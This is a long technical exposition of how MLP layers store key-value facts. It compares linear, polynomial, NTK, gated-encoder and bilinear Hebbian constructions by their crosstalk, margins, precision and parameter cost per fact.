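The degree of the polynomial in the output weights thus determines the power of the keys' inner product. The constant cₖ is the same for all facts, so it doesn't affect which value scores highest, provided that B changes sign if cₖ is negative. With k = 1 the layer reduces to the Hebbian matrix. Nichani and colleagues note that the higher powers resemble the polynomial memories that Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield proposed in 2016.

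### Crosstalk at d = 100

Raising overlaps to a power barely changes the signal, since the inner product of a key with itself is 1, but it shrinks the crosstalk. At d = 100, two random keys or two random values have an inner product of about 0.1. The crosstalk is the same sum as for the Hebbian matrix, except that each key overlap is now raised to the kth power:

| k | Typical size of ⟨kₗ, x⟩ᵏ for two different keys | Crosstalk with 10,000 facts | Facts at which the crosstalk reaches 0.1 |
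|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.038 | 71,000 |

The sizes are root mean squares, which are larger than 0.1² and 0.1³ because squaring or cubing gives more weight to occasional large overlaps. The crosstalk is the standard deviation of a score, and the right value's score is 1 after dividing by cₖ. The table leaves out the term from the wrong value's own key. That term is typically as large as the entry in the second column.

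With 10,000 facts and the same keys and values, crosstalk is as large as the signal in the linear memory but stays below 4% in the cubic memory. The limiting formula for the best linear map gives only about 750 facts at d = 100.

### How large k has to be

The crosstalk variance scales as F/d^(k+1), with a constant that depends on k. One factor of 1/d comes from the overlap of the values, and the other k come from the overlap of the keys. The number of facts can therefore grow like d^(k+1) if the layer is wide enough to compute the kernel accurately.

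A layer of width m has about md weights in B, so it can hope to store about md facts. The crosstalk stays under control at F = md if d^(k+1) is at least md, which means

k ≥ log m / log d.

For a layer with m = 4d, the right-hand side is 1.3 at d = 100 and 1.2 at d = 1,000, so k = 2 is enough for the usual MLP shapes. Much wider layers need a larger k.

The width also matters because K is an average over m random hidden units, so it deviates from the ideal kernel by a random amount of order 1/√m. These deviations add another kind of crosstalk, with variance of order F/(md), so md has to exceed F.

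The constants in that estimate are large. For ReLU and k = 2, the added variance is about 2πF/(md) relative to the squared signal. At d = 1,000, 100,000 facts are more than any linear map can store. The Gaussian estimate used to derive the Hebbian matrix's limit of α = 1/8 implies that the random layer needs about 59,500 hidden units to store them. That is 1,190 parameters per fact, compared with 2,000 for a layer with one hidden unit per fact. Ignoring the crosstalk of the ideal kernel, the random layer needs about 100 log F parameters per fact whatever d is, while a layer with one unit per fact needs 2d. The random layer therefore needs fewer parameters only when d is large, and at d = 100 it needs more.

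### Why the input weights have to change too

In the version described so far, the input weights A are random and only B depends on the facts. Such a layer is a linear map applied to m fixed features, so, like the linear map, it stores fewer facts when many of them share the same value. If there are only two values, the answers depend on a single vector of m numbers, so by Cover's count the layer can store about 2m facts instead of md. With d = 1,000 and m = 4,000, that is 8,000 yes-or-no facts in eight million parameters.

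Nichani and colleagues say only that they need the neural tangent kernel "for technical reasons", but shared values show one benefit of using it. The neural tangent kernel describes how a network's output responds to small changes in its weights. If the input weights of a hidden unit change from aᵢ to aᵢ + δqᵢ, the unit's output changes by about

δ σ′(⟨aᵢ, x⟩) ⟨qᵢ, x⟩,

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. Output weights proportional to 1/δ cancel the δ. A second unit with the old weights and the opposite output weight removes the part that was there before the change. This is the same pair of nearly equal units that Bubeck and colleagues used inside their slabs.

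The NTK construction draws both aᵢ and the output direction bᵢ at random and puts the facts into

qᵢ = (1/m) Σₗ hₖ(⟨aᵢ, kₗ⟩) ⟨bᵢ, vₗ⟩ kₗ.

For an input x, averaging over bᵢ turns bᵢ⟨bᵢ, vₗ⟩ into the value vₗ, and averaging over aᵢ gives the kth power of ⟨kₗ, x⟩. The factor ⟨qᵢ, x⟩ contributes one more ⟨kₗ, x⟩, so the kernel is ⟨kₗ, x⟩ᵏ⁺¹. Each hidden unit now has d adjustable numbers in qᵢ, and all of them affect every output number. The layer therefore has md numbers for storing facts, even if there are only two distinct values. The theorem for this construction no longer assumes that every key has a different value.

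Bubeck and colleagues had built a similar network for a single output number. The direction u is random, and w is the sum of the keys on the positive side of the hyperplane, each multiplied by its answer. They then add more pairs of units, each fitted to the errors that remain. If the keys are well spread and F is at most a fixed power of d, reaching a relative squared error of ε takes on the order of (F/d) log(1/ε) pairs. Using random hyperplanes avoids the search for planes through particular keys, but the total weight is still at least of order F√F.

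### What the theorem guarantees

Nichani and colleagues' theorem covers random keys and values. For any fixed ε > 0, if d is at least F^ε and F is large enough, then with high probability the layer stores all the facts once md exceeds F times a power of log F. This condition on d is far weaker than the linear map's requirement that d² exceed 2F log F. For example, a million facts at d = 100 satisfy d ≥ F^ε with ε = 1/3.

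Dugan and colleagues put the guarantee at a factor of log¹¹ F short of the information-theoretic optimum. Since the optimum is about F log F parameters when every key has its own value, the guarantee requires about F log¹² F parameters. At a million facts, log¹² F is about 5 × 10¹³, so the theorem gives no useful bound for layers of practical size.

These logarithms come from the proof technique. The margin between the right value and one wrong value is a polynomial in the random vectors, and the proof has to show that this margin is positive for all pairs of keys and wrong values at once. It does so with a general inequality for polynomials of random variables, which adds one factor of log F for each degree of the polynomial. The degree is at most 4q + 4, where q is the degree of the activation function, which gives 12 for q = 2. The formal theorem requires q to be greater than 2, so its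 exponent is higher.

A sharper proof would probably remove most of the logarithms, as one did for the Hebbian matrix. The large constants are harder to dismiss. Dugan and colleagues found that in practice NTK layers need 5 to 150 times as many parameters as their own construction.

The formal theorem also doesn't apply to ReLU. It assumes that the activation is a polynomial whose Hermite coefficients cⱼ are all nonzero. ReLU is not a polynomial, and its coefficients are zero for every odd degree above 1, because max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and |z| is an even function. The proof uses an even k, so it needs a kernel with odd power k + 1, for which ReLU gives zero signal. An odd k avoids this problem but loses a symmetry that the proof uses to cancel the cross terms. The zero odd coefficients also prevent a plain ReLU layer from producing the cubic kernel in the table, although it can produce the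 quadratic one.

The construction has one practical advantage over the slabs. Nichani and colleagues note that gradient descent on a convex loss can learn it, because the random parts of the weights stay fixed and the output is linear in the vectors qᵢ.

### Many facts in one weight

A deep network can store far more facts than it has parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that a ReLU network can memorise labels for any F well-separated keys with about √F parameters, up to logarithmic factors, plus about d more to read the input. The network has at most 12 hidden units per layer, and the number of layers grows like √F.

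Their construction has three stages:

1. The first layers project every key onto a line and scale the result, so that each key becomes a number at least 2 away from all the others.
2. The network divides the sorted numbers into about √(F log F) intervals with √(F/log F) keys in each. For each interval it has two very large integers among its weights. One contains the rounded positions of all the keys in the interval, written one after another in binary. The other contains their labels in the same order. When a key arrives, the network finds its interval and passes on the two integers.
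3. The last layers read the integers piece by piece, compare each stored position with the key, and output the label at the place where they match.

The third stage reads individual bits with ReLU units. Two ReLU units can fold a number z between 0 and 1, mapping it to 2z if z is at most one half and to 2 − 2z otherwise. Folding moves all the binary digits of z one place to the left and, if the first digit was 1, also swaps 0s and 1s. For example, 0.101 in binary (5/8) becomes 0.10111…, which equals 0.11 (3/4). Each further fold brings the next digit to the front, so a narrow network with many layers can read a long string of bits from one number.

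For a million facts with a million possible labels, there are about 4,460 intervals with 224 keys each. A label takes 20 bits, so the integer that holds an interval's labels has about 4,480 bits. For random unit-length keys at d = 1,000, a position takes about 49 bits, so the integer that holds the positions has about 11,000 bits. Together, the integers for all intervals contain about 69 million bits. The labels take up 20 million of these, which is exactly the counting limit, and the key positions take up the rest. The network has few weights, but one weight can take as much space as nearly 700 ordinary 16-bit weights.

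Vardi and colleagues prove that no network can avoid this trade-off between parameter count and precision. In their version of the counting limit, a network with P parameters of b bits can store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for at most about Pb + P log P keys. The P log P term appears because they count only nonzero weights, so the choice of which connections exist also carries information. To store F facts with F^(1−ε) parameters, for ε up to 1/2, a network needs about F^ε bits per parameter, and they give constructions that match this up to logarithmic factors. The counting limit would allow fewer than √F parameters if each had enough bits, but a ReLU network with P parameters cannot give arbitrary labels to more than about P² keys at any precision.

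The savings are also hard to obtain in practice. A network with 12 units per layer can have up to 156 weights and biases in each layer, and it needs more than 10,000 layers to read strings of 11,000 bits one digit at a time. To store a million facts, it may need at least as many parameters as facts. It also outputs each label as a single number, and converting that number into a vector that decodes to the right value would take more weights. Nichani and colleagues call such constructions "unwieldy" and say they are not learnable when the precision of the weights grows only like a power of log F.

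The trick depends on depth. With L layers it uses about F/L parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and Vardi and colleagues use earlier bounds to show that no network of that depth can do much better. A single ReLU layer has a fixed depth, so even with unlimited precision it needs at least on the order of F/log F parameters to store F arbitrary yes-or-no facts.

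## Storing facts in a gated layer

The slab networks for ReLU layers store one number per key in about eight parameters. A value has d numbers, though, and storing each of them separately brings the cost back to order dF. Argmax decoding leaves room for something cheaper. A layer can compute a short list of numbers for each key, provided that a fixed matrix then expands the list into an output that decodes to the right value. Dugan and colleagues build a gated layer on this idea in three steps:

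1. Give each of the V values a code, which is a list of r numbers with r much smaller than d, and choose a d × r matrix D that expands every code into an output that decodes to its value.
2. Build a gated encoder that maps each key exactly to the code of its value.
3. Multiply the result by D.

The whole layer computes D E(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax). The entries of σ(Gx) are the gates. E is an r × m matrix of zeros and ones that sums the hidden units within each of r blocks, one block per code number. The product DE takes the place of B, so the encoder and decoder fit into a single gated layer.

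### Six keys by hand

The encoder is easiest to follow for two-hot keys, which have one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and zeros elsewhere. There are six such keys in three dimensions. Suppose the encoder has to return a different number from 1 to 6 for each key. Let the gates be max(0, x), so that G is the identity matrix, and let A have the rows (0, −1, −2), (−3, 0, −4) and (−5, −6, 0). The encoder multiplies each gate by the matching entry of Ax and adds the three products.

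| Key x | Gates max(0, x) | Ax | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −3, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, −5) | 2 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 3, −1) | 3 |
| (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 4, −6) | 4 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−2, −1, 5) | 5 |
| (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, −4, 6) | 6 |

The position of the 1 in the key opens one gate, which selects a row of A. The position of the −1 then selects the entry in that row that holds the negative of the answer. The same method works for any six answers. A linear function could not produce the answers in this example, because it must give opposite outputs for (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), whose answers are 1 and 3.

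In d dimensions there are d(d − 1) such keys, and A and G each have d² entries, so the encoder uses about two parameters per key. At d = 1,000 it stores 999,000 arbitrary numbers in two million weights.

These keys don't need the gates. Dugan and colleagues also give a ReLU version that computes max(0, Ax − 1) and sums the entries. For answers between 0 and 1, A has ones on its diagonal and the negated answers everywhere else. Given the key with 1 in place i and −1 in place j, unit i outputs the answer, and every other unit receives zero or less, so it outputs zero. This version has one matrix instead of two, so it needs half as many parameters.

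### Random gates and a linear system

For ordinary keys no such tidy arrangement exists, but the recipe carries over: fix the gates first, then solve for A. Take one block of h hidden units, which has to return one number oᵢ for each key kᵢ. If gₛ and aₛ are the rows of G and A in this block, the requirement is

Σₛ σ(⟨gₛ, kᵢ⟩) ⟨aₛ, kᵢ⟩ = oᵢ for every key i.

Dugan and colleagues draw G at random, which fixes every gate value and turns the requirement into F linear equations in the hd entries of A. If the equations have linearly independent coefficients, a solution exists for every choice of the numbers oᵢ. Linear independence requires at least as many unknowns as equations, so hd must be at least F.

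The gates must also vary enough from key to key. Each key has a list of h gate values, and its equation's coefficients are all the products of a gate value with an entry of the key. Suppose the gate lists of some group of keys span only q dimensions. The coefficients of that group then lie in a space of qd dimensions, so at most qd of its equations can be independent. The system therefore needs

d · rank(Σ_S) ≥ |S| for every group S of keys,

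where Σ_S is the matrix of the group's gate values and |S| is the number of keys in it. With constant gates the rank is 1, and the encoder, now a linear map, handles at most d keys.

For any fixed table of gate values, Dugan and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient for generic keys, meaning all keys except a set of measure zero. They only need to find one set of keys for which the system is solvable, because solvability fails only where certain determinants are all zero. These determinants are polynomials in the entries of the keys, and a polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere. They choose keys that each have a single nonzero coordinate. Keys that use different coordinates involve different unknowns, so the system splits into d smaller ones. The matroid union theorem, a result from combinatorics, then shows that the keys can be divided among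 the coordinates so that every smaller system is solvable.

In the real encoder the gate values depend on the keys, so it remains to show that random gates meet the condition. They do if σ is analytic (equal to a power series near every point) and not a polynomial, as Swish is. The reason is that σ(t), σ(2t), σ(3t) and so on are then linearly independent functions. Suppose that β₁σ(t) + β₂σ(2t) + … + β_N σ(Nt) were zero for every t. For each power tᵏ that appears in the series of σ, this would require

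β₁ + β₂2ᵏ + … + β_N Nᵏ = 0.

If σ is not a polynomial, its power series has infinitely many nonzero terms. For large k the last term in the sum outweighs the others, so β_N must be zero, and repeating the argument shows that the remaining coefficients are zero too. A polynomial of degree q has at most q + 1 powers, so any q + 2 of these functions are linearly dependent. Widening a block with polynomial gates therefore eventually stops adding independent gate values. With Swish gates, hd ≥ F is enough to store F facts.

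With ReLU gates, a key can leave every gate closed, and its output is then zero whatever A is. If there are ten random gates and no biases, each key has a 1 in 1,024 chance of this. At d = 1,000, where hd equals F, this would happen to about ten of the 10,000 keys. In a block of 1,000 gates, it practically never happens.

When hd = F, A and G together have 2F entries, twice the minimum number of parameters any layer needs to return F arbitrary numbers. The NTK construction also uses random gates, but it sets the remaining weights with a Hebbian sum, which leaves crosstalk. Solving the linear system removes the crosstalk entirely.

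A layer without gates can approximate this encoder. Dugan and colleagues first solve the gated problem with the slope σ′ as the gate function, then replace each gated unit with a pair of nearly equal ordinary units, as in the slabs and the NTK construction. With ReLU, this construction generalises the slab network of Bubeck and colleagues and needs up to four times fewer parameters. The pairs have as many input weights in total as A and G, but those weights must be more precise.

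Yes-or-no facts again need only one number per key. With a million keys at d = 1,000, the gated layer needs 1,000 hidden units and three million parameters. That is three parameters per fact, compared with eight in the slab network.

### The best output for a value

With more than two values, the layer needs codes that D can expand into outputs that score clearly highest with the correct value. A value's own vector, though the natural target, can be a poor or even wrong choice of output. Dugan and colleagues give the example v₁ = e₁ and v₂ = 2e₁, where e₁ is a unit vector. The output e₁, which is v₁ itself, scores 1 with v₁ and 2 with v₂, so it decodes to v₂. The output −e₁ scores −1 and −2, so it decodes to v₁, with the largest lead that any output of length 1 can give.

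If we add a third value v₃ = 3e₁, no output decodes to v₂, because the score of v₂ is always the average of the other two scores. For the same reason, no layer of any kind can store a fact whose value is a weighted average of other values.

Decodability measures how far a set of values is from this situation:

ρ(V) = max over u₁, …, u_V of the smallest ⟨vᵢ − vⱼ, uᵢ⟩ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖) over all pairs i ≠ j.

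The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the output uᵢ and the direction from the competitor vⱼ to the right value vᵢ. The best uᵢ therefore minimises the largest angle to any of these difference vectors, and convex optimisation can find it. In the example of e₁ and 2e₁, ρ is 1, its highest possible value. Adding 3e₁ lowers ρ to 0, because the best output for 2e₁ is then at right angles to e₁ and gives all three values the same score. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* that a small ρ means the values are tightly packed and take more parameters to separate.

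The toy values v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8) all have length 1, but a value's own vector still isn't the best output. The hardest value to separate from the others is v₂, which lies between them. If the layer outputs v₂ itself, the output's cosine is 0.71 with v₂ − v₁ and 0.32 with v₂ − v₃. Tilting the output away from v₃, to the direction (0.23, 0.97), makes both cosines 0.53, which is ρ for this set.

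For random unit vectors, outputting the values themselves is nearly good enough. Dugan and colleagues prove that ρ is at least √((1 − μ)/2), where μ is the coherence, the largest overlap between any two values. Since μ shrinks as d grows, this lower bound approaches 1/√2, or about 0.71.

### Decodability as a predictor of size

Dugan and colleagues tested how well ρ predicts the size of a layer. They stretched random unit vectors by different amounts along different directions, which lowers ρ, and searched for the smallest layer that stored a random set of a fixed number of facts without error. ρ accounted for more than 97% of the variation in size, both for their construction and for MLPs trained by gradient descent. Coherence accounted for about 44% and 10%, respectively. One reason coherence predicts size poorly is that adding the same vector to every value raises all the overlaps but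 adds the same amount to every score, so the right value still scores highest.

The test varied ρ by stretching the values, but a gated layer can include the stretching in B without extra parameters, just as a linear map can include it in W. The smallest layer that could store the facts is therefore the same size before and after stretching, although ρ can differ greatly. So the correlation shows how hard stretched values are for this construction and for gradient descent, not that a gated layer needs more parameters when ρ is small.

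### Expanding short codes with a random matrix

The decoder compresses each target output uᵢ to r numbers and then expands it again with the same random matrix. D has independent Gaussian entries, the code for value i is cᵢ = Dᵀuᵢ, and the layer's output is Dcᵢ. The lead of the right value over a competitor is then

⟨vᵢ − vⱼ, Dcᵢ⟩ = ⟨Dᵀ(vᵢ − vⱼ), Dᵀuᵢ⟩.

Both vectors on the right-hand side are random projections to r dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections approximately preserve inner products, apart from a common factor r. To see how large r has to be, take any fixed vector z. The probability that ‖Dᵀz‖²/r differs from ‖z‖² by more than a fraction ε is at most 2 exp(−ε²r/8). For unit vectors x and y, the inner product is (‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖²)/4, so if both squared lengths are accurate to within a fraction ε, the inner product is accurate to within ±ε.

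By the definition of ρ, the lead before projection is at least ρ times the lengths of the two vectors. An error of ρ/2 on that scale halves the lead at most and can't reverse it. There are V(V − 1) pairs of a value and a competitor, each with one sum and one difference to check. Setting ε = ρ/2 and adding up the failure probabilities gives

r ≥ (32/ρ²) log(4V(V − 1)/δ),

where δ is the probability that some pair fails. So the code length is of order ρ⁻² log V. If a draw of D fails, one can detect this by computing the scores and then draw another.

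The constant 32 makes the guarantee weak at ordinary sizes. For a million values with ρ = 1/√2 and δ = 1/3, r is about 1,930. If the value vectors have length d = 1,000, r is larger than d, so the theorem's guarantee is no improvement on returning all d numbers.

Random values need a much smaller r in practice. Two orthogonal unit values have independent Gaussian codes a and b. With a as the code of the right value, the wrong value scores higher only if ⟨a, b⟩ exceeds ‖a‖². Averaged over a, the probability of this is below 2^(−r/2). For the right value to score higher in all of about V² pairs, r needs to be about 4 log₂ V, or 80 numbers for a million values. Random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so this is a fair estimate.

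### What the layer costs

Each code number needs a block of at least F/d hidden units, so the whole layer has width m = rF/d. A and G then have rF entries each and D has rd, for a total of 2rF + rd parameters. With r of order ρ⁻² log V, the total is of order ρ⁻²F log V. If ρ stays above a constant as the set grows, as it does for random values, this is the same order as the counting limit.

| Construction | Parameters, up to constants | Hidden width m | Keys | Values |
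|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: all d output numbers stored exactly | dF | F | generic | ρ > 0 |
| NTK construction | F log¹² V | (F/d) log¹² V | random on a sphere | random on a sphere, V = F |
| Gated encoder with random decoder | ρ⁻²F log V | (F/d) ρ⁻² log V | generic | ρ > 0 |
| Square linear map at its limit | F log F | none | random | random, one per key |
| Counting limit | F log V | (F/d) log V | any | any |

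The linear map can store the facts with the same order of parameters as the gated layer, but only if d² grows with F log F. The gated layer can do this at any d by adding hidden units.

For a million facts at d = 1,000, a layer with codes of 80 numbers has 80,000 hidden units and about 160 million parameters, or 160 per fact. Storing the product DE as an ordinary matrix B raises the total to 240 per fact, even though B has only 80 different columns. A layer with one hidden unit per fact takes 2,000 parameters per fact, and Hebbian output weights on random ReLU units take about 1,400 by the earlier estimate of 100 log F. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives a newer closed-form layer from an analysis of the decoding margin. For values spread evenly in all directions, it needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions that store the same number of facts.

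For small fact sets, the linear map needs fewer parameters. At d = 1,000 it can store at most 46,500 facts, using 21 to 22 weights each. For that many facts, the gated construction would need codes of about r = 62 numbers and 124 parameters per fact, nearly six times as many. It needs more because it has to return every code number exactly, which imposes r equations per fact, whereas the best linear map only has to satisfy inequalities. The gated layer's advantage begins when there are too many facts for the linear map's d² weights to store.

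The gated layer's advantage over a linear map is larger when facts have few possible values, because the code length depends on the number of values, V. With 200 countries as the values, codes of about 31 numbers suffice, so each fact takes about 62 parameters, and the number of facts can grow with m. A linear map with d = 1,000 holds on the order of 38,000 such facts, however wide its factors are.

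### Precision and conditioning

"Generic keys" excludes only a set of measure zero, but keys close to that set also cause problems. If two keys nearly coincide and have different codes, the encoder's output must change quickly between them, which requires large weights. If the keys span only q of the d dimensions, a block needs F/q hidden units instead of F/d. The theorem guarantees the right code only at the exact keys, not at slightly perturbed ones.

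Even with well-spread keys, the linear system can be hard to solve accurately. When hd is exactly F, its matrix is square. If the entries were independent random numbers, the largest singular value would exceed the smallest by a factor of order F, which magnifies rounding errors about a million times for a million facts. Doubling the number of hidden units would reduce that ratio to about 6. The real entries are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a usable layer needs some spare width. Written out in full, the matrix for a million facts has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes in 32-bit numbers.

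The codes need little precision. Dugan and colleagues prove that a decoder with random entries of 1 and −1 still works if every code number is off by a fraction of just under ρ/8, or nearly 9% for ρ = 0.71. For two-hot keys and values, this allows weights with a fixed number of bits. Every code number is the difference of two random signs, so the encoder matrix contains only −2, 0 and 2. The layer comes within a constant factor of the counting limit in bits as well as in parameters.

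For random keys, Dugan and colleagues state that each weight needs on the order of log F bits, which would put the layer one logarithm above the limit. But their theorem doesn't cover the encoder they build. The theorem assumes that F is at least a large constant times hd, because the proof needs many more equations than unknowns to bound the weights. The encoder needs hd ≥ F, because a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution for most targets. The theorem also assumes that the gate function averages to zero over random gates, but Swish has a positive average. So the number of bits per weight is unproven for random keys, and nothing bounds it for arbitrary generic keys.

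### Whether training finds these weights

Dugan and colleagues show that their construction and trained MLPs follow the same trend as the number of facts grows, and they offer the encoder and decoder as a mechanism sufficient to produce it. But two layers can follow the same trend by different means. The trained MLPs need about 20 times fewer parameters, so the closed-form weights don't describe what gradient descent finds. Training can adjust every parameter, but in the closed-form weights G and D are random and contain nothing about which key goes with which value, so about half the parameters store no facts.

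Training the codes and D first, then an encoder that reproduces the codes, closes most of the gap but leaves a factor of about four. The encoder still has to match fixed codes, while a layer trained end to end only has to rank the right value first. The rank of B offers a direct test of whether a trained layer passes its answers through a short code. In the construction, B has rank r, which would be about 80 for a million random values at d = 1,000. If a trained layer that stores the same facts has a B of much higher rank, it doesn't use a short code.

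## Storing facts in a bilinear layer

Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes a product of two linear functions, without the non-polynomial activation that the gated encoder relies on. Two such units are enough to store the toy fact set that no linear map can store, in which k₂ and k₃ share the value v₁ and k₁ has the value v₂. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two entries of the input. The first unit computes x₂ · x₂, and the second computes (x₁ − 4x₂/3)(x₁ + 4x₂/3) = x₁² − 16x₂²/9. The units output 0 and 1 for k₁ = (1, 0), and 0.36 and 0 for both k₂ and k₃. If the columns of B are v₁/0.36 and v₂, the layer maps every key exactly to its value.

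A bilinear layer can also store large sets of random facts using products. Its lack of an activation function limits it only when the layer is very wide, when the facts have few distinct values, or when some keys are negatives of others.

### Hebbian output weights on random products

The closed-form memory in *MLPs are Hebbians* takes three steps:

1. Draw the rows aᵣ of A and gᵣ of G from a standard Gaussian distribution, without looking at the facts.
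2. For each key k, compute the hidden vector φ(k), whose entries are ⟨aᵣ, k⟩⟨gᵣ, k⟩/√m.
3. Apply the Hebbian rule to the hidden vectors, so that B = Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ, where vᵢ is the value that belongs to kᵢ.

The output for an input x is then the sum of all the values, each weighted by

K(kᵢ, x) = (1/m) Σᵣ ⟨aᵣ, kᵢ⟩⟨aᵣ, x⟩⟨gᵣ, kᵢ⟩⟨gᵣ, x⟩.

For a Gaussian vector a, the average of ⟨a, k⟩⟨a, x⟩ is ⟨k, x⟩. Since aᵣ and gᵣ are independent, each term of the sum averages to ⟨k, x⟩². The kernel is therefore an estimate of the squared inner product of the two keys, based on m random samples.

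The quadratic ReLU memory with Hermite output weights approximates the same kernel as the bilinear layer with more noise. For two nearly orthogonal keys, the variance of the sampling error, relative to the squared signal, is about 1/m for the bilinear kernel and about 2π/m for ReLU. The ReLU variance is larger because a ReLU output also contains constant and linear parts that cancel only over many units.

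### From crosstalk to a margin

Suppose every key has its own value and all vectors are random with length 1. The margin of the right value vᵢ over a wrong value vⱼ is

K(kᵢ, kᵢ)⟨vᵢ − vⱼ, vᵢ⟩ + Σₜ≠ᵢ K(kₜ, kᵢ)⟨vᵢ − vⱼ, vₜ⟩.

The first term is the signal, and both of its factors are close to 1. The sum is the crosstalk. When m is well below d², each kernel value in the sum is mostly sampling error, with variance 1/m. Each ⟨vᵢ − vⱼ, vₜ⟩ has variance 2/d, because the difference of two nearly orthogonal unit vectors has squared length 2. The sum has F terms of random sign, so the crosstalk has standard deviation √(2F/(md)).

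There are about F² pairs of a key and a wrong value, and the largest of F² Gaussian numbers is about 2√(log F) standard deviations. The smallest margin is therefore about 1 − √8 · √(F log F / (md)). *MLPs are Hebbians* proves a bound of this form. With high probability, the smallest margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

for some constant C. In its experiments, a curve of this shape accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the smallest margin as F and m changed.

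The bound is positive when md exceeds C²F log F. The layer has 3md parameters, so a parameter count of order F log F is enough to make the bound positive. The counting limit is of the same order when every key has its own value.

The theorem does not give a value for C, so this example assumes C = √8, as the Gaussian estimate suggests. For 100,000 facts at d = 1,000, F log F is 1.15 million, so the layer needs about 9,210 hidden units, or 27.6 million parameters (276 per fact). At this width the smallest margin is barely above zero, and doubling the width raises it to 0.29. The required width is proportional to C².

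Under this assumption, the layer needs 24 log F parameters per fact, compared with 8 log F for the Hebbian matrix and about 100 log F for random ReLU units. The bilinear layer needs three times as many parameters as the matrix because only B contains information about the facts. At m = d, the two store about the same number of facts. The advantage of the bilinear layer is that m can grow while d stays fixed.

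That advantage ends at a width m of about d². The proof assumes that m lies between L³ and d²/L, where L is the logarithm of F² times a large constant. In the worked case L is at least 23, so the theorem covers widths from about 12,200 to 43,400 at most, and the estimated width of 9,210 is just below that range. The upper limit exists because the keys overlap. Once m passes d², the sampling error is smaller than the squared overlaps, which extra width doesn't reduce, so the crosstalk in each score levels off at √(3F/d³). By the same Gaussian estimate, F log F can be at most d³/24 at any width, which limits the memory to about 2.8 million facts at d = 1,000.

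The number of hidden units, m, sets a lower bound on the crosstalk, however the units are chosen. The kernel values for all pairs of keys form an F × F matrix, scaled so that the diagonal entries are 1. This matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to F. Their squares therefore add up to at least F²/m, and so do the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes F to that sum, so the squared crosstalk weights of an average key add up to at least F/m − 1. Random products give about F/m + 3F/d², which is close to this bound when m is small compared with both F and d². *MLPs are Hebbians* concludes that no kernel with m hidden units can improve on the F log F / (md) scaling by more than constant and logarithmic factors, provided that the kernel doesn't depend on the values. This limit doesn't apply to trained layers, because gradient descent can adapt A and G to the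 values.

The margin also determines how coarsely the weights can be rounded. If the values have length 1, rounding changes no answer as long as it moves every output by less than a quarter of the smallest margin. When F is at most a fixed power of d and the margin stays above a constant, a number of bits proportional to log d is therefore enough for each weight. The total is of order F log F log d bits, a factor of log d above the counting limit.

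### Every MLP as a Hebbian memory

*MLPs are Hebbians* takes its title from a theorem about all MLPs, including trained ones. Any MLP outputs Bφ(x), where φ(x) is its vector of hidden units. Run it on F stored keys and record the outputs yᵢ = Bφ(kᵢ). Let Σ̂ = (1/F) Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)φ(kᵢ)ᵀ be the m × m matrix of average products between hidden units. The Hebbian rule, applied to the recorded outputs, gives

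(1/F) Σᵢ yᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ = BΣ̂.

Multiplying by Σ̂⁻¹ recovers B, so for every input x the MLP is exactly a Hebbian memory of its own outputs, with the kernel φ(k)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ(x). This multiplication is called whitening because it makes the hidden units uncorrelated and equally large across the stored keys. Σ̂ must be invertible, which requires at least m keys.

The theorem gives all MLPs a common form, so a researcher can compute the kernel of a trained layer and split its margins into signal and crosstalk. It doesn't explain how a trained layer comes to store its facts, because the proof works for any m inputs with linearly independent hidden vectors, even inputs unrelated to the facts. The proof uses the same algebra that lets linear regression recover exact coefficients from noiseless data. The matrices A and G, which determine the kernel, can be anything. The recorded outputs also don't have to resemble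 the values, as the 2 × 2 matrix for the toy facts showed.

*MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, describes the kernel as a soft lookup, in which the term for the queried key is large and the others are small. This describes the random-product memory well. In the whitened form, however, a key's own output has an average weight of m/F, because the F weights φ(kᵢ)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ(kᵢ)/F add up to m. With 100,000 keys and 10,000 hidden units, that is 10%. The outputs recorded for the other 99,999 keys supply the remaining 90%, so they are part of the answer rather than noise.

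### Improving the output weights, then the input weights

The same whitening step improves the closed-form memory. The whitened variant keeps A and G random but multiplies the Hebbian output matrix by (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ = 10⁻⁶ keeps the inverse stable. The resulting output matrix B solves a regression that predicts the values from the hidden units. *MLPs are Hebbians* proves that, for a fixed average signal, whitening minimizes the sum of all squared kernel values. The minimum equals the eigenvalue bound above, so the sum of the squared crosstalk weights for an average key drops to F/m − 1.

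How much whitening helps depends on the ratio of F to m. For 100,000 facts at d = 1,000, the Gaussian estimate gives a width of about 8,430 with whitening and 9,470 without it, once the overlaps of the keys are included. For 10,000 facts at d = 100, the unwhitened memory fails at every width because it can store at most about 4,900 facts. The whitened memory needs about 4,240 hidden units, or 127 parameters per fact.

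These estimates fit the experiments in *MLPs are Hebbians*, which describes the whitened variant as the first closed-form MLP to reach the F log F rate in practice. The tests used dimensions from 64 to 128 and up to d² facts. At d = 64, the estimated limit for the unwhitened memory is about 1,500 facts, while the tests went up to 4,096. Whitening helps even more when the keys are clustered. However, the inverse depends on all the keys, so adding a fact is no longer as simple as adding one outer product.

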